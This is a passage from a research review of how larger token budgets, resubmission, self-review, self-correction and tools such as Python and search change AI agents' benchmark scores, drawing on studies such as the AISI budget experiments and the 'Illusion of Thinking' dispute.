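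Another of their experiments shows the value of evidence more directly. They kept a set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and gave the judge access to the project's code, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

The table shows how much of the possible gain each method captured, where 0% means no better than a single attempt and 100% means always picking a correct attempt if there is one.

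| Model and tasks | Method of selection | One attempt | Selected | Coverage | Gain captured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, four benchmarks | Average of ten reward models | 68.4% | 69.1% | 91.9% | 3% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Same answers | Majority vote | 68.4% | 72.2% | 91.9% | 16% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Same answers | Weaver | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
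| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | Judge without the project's code | about 63% | 67.0% | 79.2% | 24% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
| Same patches | Judge with the project's code | about 63% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 40% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | Critics, then paired comparisons | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |

### Models as judges of their own work

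An agent without a test or a second model has to rely on its own judgment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote patches for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each model then reviewed its own patches in a fresh session and estimated the chance that each patch was correct. The models could read the code during review but had no test results.

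| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Overconfidence alone would not prevent selection, because adding 40 points to every estimate leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged. The bigger problem is that the scores in the last column are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the estimates contained little information about which patches worked.

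Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of confirming that the patch was correct reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct because it looked like the code around it. The reviewer asked to look for bugs followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all the tasks, asking for bugs seemed to improve the ranking for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

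Comparing attempts side by side may be easier than grading them one at a time. On school mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that a critic grading answers separately often gave several of them the same top score, with ties in 56% of cases with two answers and 93% of cases with eight. Comparing answers in pairs consistently captured 77% to 80% of the possible gain.

### Self-correction without feedback

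A model can also revise a single attempt instead of choosing between several. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was right. With that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, since it could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also tested debate between several copies of a model, which reached 83.0% with nine responses per question, compared with 88.2% for a simple vote.

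Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many correct ones it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × spoiling rate

where A is the accuracy before revision. Suppose a model repairs 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 3% of its correct ones. If it starts at 50%, it gains 18.5 points, but if it starts at 95%, it loses almost a point. Strong models have few errors left to repair and many correct answers to spoil.

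Zhang tested 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Some of the gains were large, but they are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, however, the older Llama 3 8B solved most GSM8K problems in at least three-quarters of its attempts, so the first answers in Zhang's test were probably poor for reasons other than the model's ability.

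Newer models do better at correcting their own answers when those answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) included SAT problems in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In these problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be very hard, although checking them is straightforward. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

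On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, which could be chance. It changed about three-quarters of its few correct answers to wrong ones and got other questions right instead, much as it would have by guessing. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among the same number of responses, so the simpler method of voting might have produced even some of the real gains. The 2023 finding is therefore too sweeping for current models, but its explanation that revision works when the model can tell that something is wrong holds up well.

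Code falls in between, because an agent can run it but has to decide what to check. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), agents that repeatedly reviewed their own repairs on SWE-bench Verified left the code unchanged in 78% to 85% of the reviews. Another method had the agent search through up to eight combinations of location and repair approach, and write small programs that reproduced the bug. A program earned no credit if it passed on both versions of the code, because that result didn't distinguish them. Without access to the official tests, this search solved 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% for a method that used eight samples, and took about half as many steps.

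## What do larger budgets and repeated submissions do to benchmark scores?

The harness limits every agent run to a certain number of tokens, turns or hours, and an agent that hasn't solved the task by then fails it. The simplest way to let an agent persist is to raise the limit, and the next simplest is to let it submit again after its first answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested both in their June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

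The main experiment used six models, all released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Each model made ten runs at every task in five benchmarks, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. On TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, the agents could run commands and Python code. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, their only tool was the one for submitting an answer. The researchers dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with 999 submissions could try every option.

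The last two of the seven benchmarks cover security. One has 71 separate challenges, and the other is a single long exercise scored by progress through 32 steps. AISI had already collected these results, from up to ten models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular had similarly concluded from AISI's security tests that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

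The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the long security exercise. These totals count the history again at every model call, so they overstate the amount of new work. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. A run ended when the agent used up its tokens or when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Runs with feedback also ended at the first correct submission.

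### Where a larger budget helped

The table compares the usual limit for each of the five main benchmarks with the limit in the study. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The last column is a rough calculation of how much each tenfold increase in tokens added.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
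| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Raw gains were clearly larger on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam than on the other benchmarks, but the token limit was raised by very different amounts, from only 37% on TerminalBench to more than 600-fold on HealthBench. Per tenfold increase in the limit, scores rose almost as fast on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The starting limit of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the longest time limit on TerminalBench, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. The usual limits therefore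 probably lower agents' scores on that benchmark by more than 1.3 points.

HealthBench is a clearer case of a budget that doesn't matter. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On the 71 security challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the long exercise, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the oldest model seemed to have reached its limit, and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

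Scores may stop rising with a larger budget because extra work doesn't help, or because the agent stops trying anything new. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% used up their 30 million tokens. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what agents could achieve if they kept trying new approaches for all 30 million tokens. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the runs without feedback reached the token limit.

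The FrontierMath result needs particular caution because it is based on only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks. The problems are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. The results on all the benchmarks come from one simple harness, and a better one might have used the tokens more effectively where scores barely changed.

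### Submitting again

Resubmission helped on all five main benchmarks. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the share of successful runs is when any correct submission counts, rather than only the first. HealthBench awards partial credit, so an answer counts as correct here if it scored above the middle of the range of the models' scores.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Average | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (with / without) |
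|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 5 / 14 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 3 / 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 13 / 12 |

Feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The first submission was correct in about a quarter of runs. With further submissions, about half of the runs with feedback included a correct answer, compared with about a third of those without it. Each "incorrect" response rules out an answer and keeps the agent searching. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended with the agent repeating itself.

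This kind of feedback is hard to get outside a benchmark, because someone who can tell whether an answer to an expert question is right usually has the answer already. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback condition most realistic for tasks that already have a verifier, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect on SWE-Bench Pro was small. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly brought the gains sooner.

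On most benchmarks, only the first few submissions helped much. Three or four produced 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the limit of 999 didn't matter. Agents kept finding correct answers for longer on Humanity's Last Exam, where each attempt can be very short.

### Credit for answers that nobody could pick out

The runs without feedback earned full credit if any submission was correct, so their scores rose partly because more submissions gave them more chances to include a correct answer. The agents did not have to identify which submission was correct.

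When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the researchers report no loss, because agents that reached a correct patch kept it. This must refer to the last submission, since the first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. A user who took the last patch would have received the whole gain without knowing whether any patch was correct. This is the study's best evidence that persistence by itself makes an agent more capable, because the agents were only invited to reconsider and were not told that an earlier patch had failed. The true gain may be somewhat smaller if the agents knew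 they could resubmit, because they may then have submitted their first patch earlier than an agent with only one chance would have.

Grading errors probably inflate the HealthBench gains from repeated attempts. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the errors went in both directions about equally, and conclude that they cancel out. That is true of an average, but taking the best of several scores favors errors that raise the score. Suppose an answer deserves 0.28 and needs 0.38 to count as correct. With normally distributed errors of that size, the grader would pass it about a third of the time. If the agent submitted ten such answers and the errors were independent, at least one would pass 98% of the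 time. The actual effect is smaller because the real errors tended to fall on the same questions.

The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. In a check against the two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so wrongly accepted answers can't explain the gains there.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models scored higher at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured reach (the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (the share of runs on those tasks that succeed) and efficiency (the output tokens that a successful run on those tasks needs).

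A model that reaches 60 of 100 tasks and solves those tasks in 80% of its runs would score about 48%, plus a little for any other tasks it solved only once. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
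| Security challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Reach hardly changed on SWE-Bench Pro, where all six models could already solve 71 of the 100 tasks. The efficiency figures could be misleading because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on all four benchmarks, but fell to about 60% on the security challenges.

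Reach and reliability are less distinct than their definitions suggest. With five runs per task, a model with a 10% chance of success at every task would reach about 8% of them under the two-run rule, while a model with a 50% chance would reach 81%. Measured reach would rise even though the weaker model could already solve every task some of the time. Some of the growth in reach may therefore come from better odds on tasks that older models could occasionally solve.

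*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were not always more reliable on the tasks they could solve. The benchmark includes 161 workplace tasks, such as scheduling and coordinating several online services, and each model attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks at least once and 70.8% every time, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% at least once and 75.2% every time. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, the share it solved every time fell from 88% to 82%. The same share fell from 79% to 75% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose slightly between two versions of GLM, a Chinese model. A likely reason for the declines is that newer models still often fail tasks they have only just become able to do.

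### One long run or ten short ones

An agent can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. Suppose a run with 10 million tokens solves a task 60% of the time. Ten independent runs with 1 million tokens each would together match that rate if each had a 9% chance of success. But if the task takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten will fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared these two uses of a budget, known as serial and parallel scaling, using the records of existing runs. They counted only the correct answers that arrived within a tenth of the budget. The table shows, for each benchmark, the average share of tasks solved at the highest budget and the total budget at which ten short runs overtook one long run. In both cases any correct submission counted, so the long run had more chances than a normal single attempt.

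| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtook one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Short runs did well on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent can reach an answer in a few thousand tokens and loses little by starting again, although grading errors probably inflate the HealthBench result. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to explore files or build up calculations before it can answer, and each of the ten short runs has to repeat that work. One long run did better on these until the budget was close to the highest level tested. Even then, short runs led on FrontierMath by only a third of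 one task.

The gain from splitting the budget was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, though the trends are rough, with six models per benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The gain shrinks partly because a model that already solves most of the tasks in one run leaves fewer for restarts to solve. But that alone wouldn't make ten runs worse than one. These models were finding correct answers late in their long runs, after the shorter runs would have stopped.

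The method may slightly understate how well agents do in short runs. The agents had a large budget during these runs, and an agent actually limited to a tenth of it might have worked faster. The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing among the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, where restarts helped greatly, users have no test they could run to find the right answer.

### Agents that waste their budget

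An agent that runs out of tokens may need more of them, or it may have stopped making progress long before. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes these cases. Government bodies from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two unnamed open-source models on two sets of security tasks, the difficult Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). They made ten runs per task, with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens.

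Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to the Cybench score of the first model, Model E, even though it had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. On both benchmarks, the gains had tailed off before 1 million tokens. Repetition may explain this, since Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29% of its runs. Model F did this in 12% of its runs and usually gave up well before the limit. The researchers had no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, so the finding about doubling the budget on hard tasks is based on Model E alone.

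Starting a new run looked more promising than extending an existing one. On 49% of Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some of its ten runs and failed in others. The same was true of Model F on 57% of tasks. On these tasks, a second run would often have succeeded where giving the first run more tokens did not.

Agents can also do worse when they have to continue. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Whenever an agent tried to finish before its history reached a set length, the harness told it to keep working. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some combinations of model and task it fell from the start. The researchers attribute the declines to the growing history, which they say interferes with the agent's reasoning and leads it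 to abandon correct answers.

The AISI curves could not show such a decline, because a run counted as solved once the agent had submitted a correct answer, whatever it did next. The main experiment by Li and colleagues also let histories accumulate without summaries, which probably made long runs harder.

Chance could explain much of Li and colleagues' evidence for abandoned answers, however. They started a new run for every length, then found tasks that an agent had solved at a shorter length but failed at a longer one. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task would get different results at two lengths half the time, even if length had no effect. Li and colleagues give this randomness as a second explanation. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence that forced persistence can do harm, and the HealthBench answers that got worse under revision also support this.

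### Budgets that help one model and not another

Newer models have given a different result on Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 of its tasks three times each with a limit of $2.10 per run. To calculate what the scores would have been with a $0.80 limit, they counted every run that cost more as a failure. The larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 55.6% to 74.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it already scored 91.5% with the $0.80 limit.

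The gain from extra budget is hard to interpret without the starting score, because very strong and weak agents can both gain little. Model E in the joint exercise gained almost nothing because it was stuck at around 10%, and GPT-5.5 because it had little left to solve.

The order of the models changed on a defensive benchmark of 31 questions about recorded security incidents. Raising the budget from $0.80 to $2.10 added 6.9 points for GPT-5.5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and nothing for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kassianik and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash new runs with a real limit of $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance, while its tool calls rose from 4,450 to 4,938. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 calls. The researchers conclude that success on these questions depends on looking in the right place, and that extra calls often come after the agent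 has missed the important evidence.

Two features of the test could hide a benefit from the larger budget. In 14 of the 93 runs at $4.20, DeepSeek V4 Flash hit a separate limit of 250 messages, so it could not have spent more money. The questions have also been public since 2017, and a larger budget cannot improve the score on questions that a model already knows the answer to. Given only the question and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, perhaps because the answers were in their training data.

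The comparison at $0.80 may overstate the gains from a larger budget, because the agents didn't know their limit. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might have submitted a good guess before the money ran out.

Some budgets control how much a model reasons rather than how long it can run. Ye and colleagues ran two models on their 161 workplace tasks at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and measured the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%, so the setting made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%.

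Gemini may have improved with extra reasoning largely because it looked more things up. At the low setting it made about six tool calls per run, half as many as GPT-5.4 did, and at the high setting it made almost twelve. Across all the models that Ye and colleagues tested, the most common cause of repeated failure was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came between medium and high, so an evaluator who had stopped at medium would have concluded that more reasoning did almost nothing for it.

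## What do tools add, and can an agent find another way when one fails?

Tools can help an agent in three ways. They can accurately carry out a step that the model would sometimes get wrong, as a calculator does with arithmetic. They can bring in information that the model doesn't have, such as the contents of a file. They can give feedback, for instance by showing that a program crashes.

### Long calculations and long puzzles

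To multiply 483 by 726 in writing, a model works out 483 × 6 = 2,898, 483 × 20 = 9,660 and 483 × 700 = 338,100, then adds the three to get 350,658. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers this way takes 400 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. If the model gets each of those about 800 steps right 99.9% of the time, its final answer will be right about 45% of the time. With a code interpreter, the model writes one line and the computer does the multiplication. The model still has to copy 40 digits into the program and up to 40 out of it, and at the same error rate it would copy them all correctly 92% of the time.

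The difference is larger for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

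Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes at least 32,767 moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) uses a figure of about ten tokens per move. At that rate, the full list takes about 330,000 tokens, more than twice the longest output that a request to Claude allows. A program that prints the same list takes only a few lines, because it states the rule and the computer works out the moves.

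*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how many steps models can complete without a tool on tasks where one wrong step ruins the answer. Models had an even chance of success at about 20 steps, though this threshold ranged from roughly 19 to 31. Accuracy fell as the written reasoning got longer. Extrapolating from the fitted curve gives a limit of 2.4 steps for 95% accuracy.

### What the proofs show

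Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model with an external memory can in principle compute anything that any computer can. In the proof, the model imitates a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical machine that can run any program given enough memory. The machine has 15 internal states and a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

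In this set-up, simple software stored the tape and prompted the model with the current state and symbol. The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, replied with the next action, which the software carried out. Schuurmans tested all 29 situations that can arise, and the model got every one right. With randomness turned off, it would always give the same reply to the same prompt, so it could run the machine for as long as the memory lasted.

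The proof is weak evidence of what an agent can do in practice, because the model only has to act as a table with 29 entries and a person has to supply the program. Even that took careful prompt design. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to instructions with an "else" branch. The method would also be slow, since a million steps at one model call per second would take more than 11 days. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves a similar result for a model without external memory, provided it can write without limit, which no real agent can.

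Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, ask whether tools let a model reach answers that it practically cannot reach with text alone. One of their arguments concerns missing information. Suppose the answer contains 256 random bits that only the tool can supply. A model without the tool has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of guessing them, while a model with the tool can request them.

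Their other argument is that, for any token limit, some problems are too large to work through in writing but can be solved by a program that fits within the limit. For example, checking ten million numbers one by one in writing takes at least ten million tokens, while a program that checks them takes a few dozen. Lin and Xu extend both arguments to search engines, automatic tests and external memory.

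The arguments show that such problems exist, but not how common they are in real work or whether a model will write the right program. A short program can also take far too long to run. A real model might use a tool badly on a problem it could have solved without one, although Lin and Xu reason that a model with tools loses nothing because it can always ignore them. Training a model to use tools can also be unreliable. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained small models with a memory tool on the Tower of Hanoi, and performance on longer puzzles depended heavily on the random starting point of training.

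### The same problems with and without Python

Lin and Xu also compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a version they trained to use Python. They tested both on problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on the 512 hardest suitable problems from Omni-MATH, a larger collection.

| Problems | One attempt, text only | One attempt, Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, Python |
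|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH (512 problems) | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, the model with Python solved about as many problems in one attempt as the text-only model did in eight. It was still ahead after 256 attempts, which suggests that Python let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, as well as succeed more often. The Python model solved about half of the problems that the text-only model never solved (15.4% of all 512), but it missed 1.8% that the text-only model did solve.

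Part of the gap may come from training. The Python model had extra reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are correct. The text-only model is listed only as Qwen3-8B, so it may not have had it. Both models were also limited to 16,384 tokens per response, which favours the one that can write a short program.

Python helped with more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. The model with Python had its largest lead over the model without it on the most algorithmic problems, but it still led by about nine points on the most abstract ones after 256 attempts.

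One example problem was to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another can be inscribed in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. Because the program tested every pair, the model didn't need to notice that a pair works exactly when one number is above 6 and the other is below 6, which a mathematician could use to calculate 2 × 94 × 5 = 940.

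However, using tools more often doesn't always help. Lin and Xu trained another version to start using Python earlier. It averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem on AIME 2025, up from 1.3, but its accuracy did not clearly change. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports that, across six models and five benchmarks, models with tools for examining images often ignored what a tool returned or used it as part of a poor plan. A minority of runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

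### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a test of reasoning should allow tools. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on four kinds of puzzle without tools. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

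Lawsen replied that the test itself caused many of the failures. In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, the player must get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models scored zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out the unsolvable cases. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise rate. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise argues that flaws in the experiment confound Apple's conclusion.

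Output limits can't explain the main result. The collapse remained after the Apple researchers removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the output limit. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports another single-pass test on the Tower of Hanoi, in which no output was cut off.

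Small, frequent errors could explain much of it. If half the attempts had gone wrong by move 40 and the error rate stayed constant, about 1% would complete all 255 moves. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, repeated the puzzles with two kinds of tool, Python and a scratchpad. On the scratchpad, the model could record the position of the disks and write its answer in instalments, for example 300 moves at a time. This removes the output limit, but the model must still get every move right, whereas Python carries out the moves itself. With tools, reasoning models solved River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles that they had failed before, and they consistently did better than ordinary models with the same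 tools. Both kinds of model still failed some puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so producing one reveals little about their ability to reason through something new. That is a good reason to ban tools in a test of unaided reasoning. But a program would be enough for someone who needs the list of moves, and for that purpose the text-only score greatly understates what the model can do.

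### When the agent has to find the facts

Tests that require tools can also reveal weaknesses that do not show up when a question includes all the facts. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took school mathematics problems from GSM8K and put each fact in a separate document, in a database of about 32,000 documents. The agent saw only the question and had to search for the facts. The mathematics stayed the same, and the researchers kept only problems that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could solve when given the right documents.

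| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per task | Tasks where it found every relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Grok-4 | 53.0% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.4% | 5.4 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower when it had to search for the facts than when they were all in the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 scored up to 80 points lower. This means that solving a problem with all the facts supplied is a poor guide to whether an agent can find them. It doesn't mean that the search tool made the agents worse, since without it they would have had almost nothing to work from. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one tool call per task, so on some tasks it did not search at all.

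When Zhu and colleagues told three open models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy barely improved. More accurate models tended to search other topics and then return to an earlier one. The researchers then added a "revisit" tool, which worked just like the ordinary search but came with instructions to use it for returning to earlier queries. This helped in most cases, even though the tool didn't let the agents reach any new information. A smaller database also helped, and Grok-4's accuracy rose from 53% to 69% when the database was one-sixteenth the size.

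The low scores also partly reflect how the researchers set up the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.7% with the standard prompt, where it often failed because it asked the user for more information. It scored 51.5% with a prompt that included examples. Every model failed the same 12% of tasks, so some of those tasks may be faulty.

### Running code and repairing it

Coding tools are especially useful for feedback. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built a benchmark called AutoExperiment from four machine-learning papers and their code. They removed one or more functions from the code and asked the agent to write them again, run the experiment and report the results. The agent passed if its results were within 5% of those from the original code.

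Kim and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline with agents that chose their own steps. In the pipeline, software found relevant text and code, had the model fill in the missing function once, and ran it. With one function missing, GPT-4o scored 8.3% in the pipeline and 35.3% as an agent. The reasoning model o3-mini improved less, from 27.8% to 33.3%.

The ability to repair code probably explains part of the gain. The agents' first version crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent got the code working, and in 18.6% it ended with correct code. The pipeline's code crashed at similar rates, but the pipeline could not repair it. Giving o3-mini more room to reason in the pipeline raised its score from 8.3% to 27.8%, where it levelled off, whereas agents reached about 38.9% when they could take more steps.

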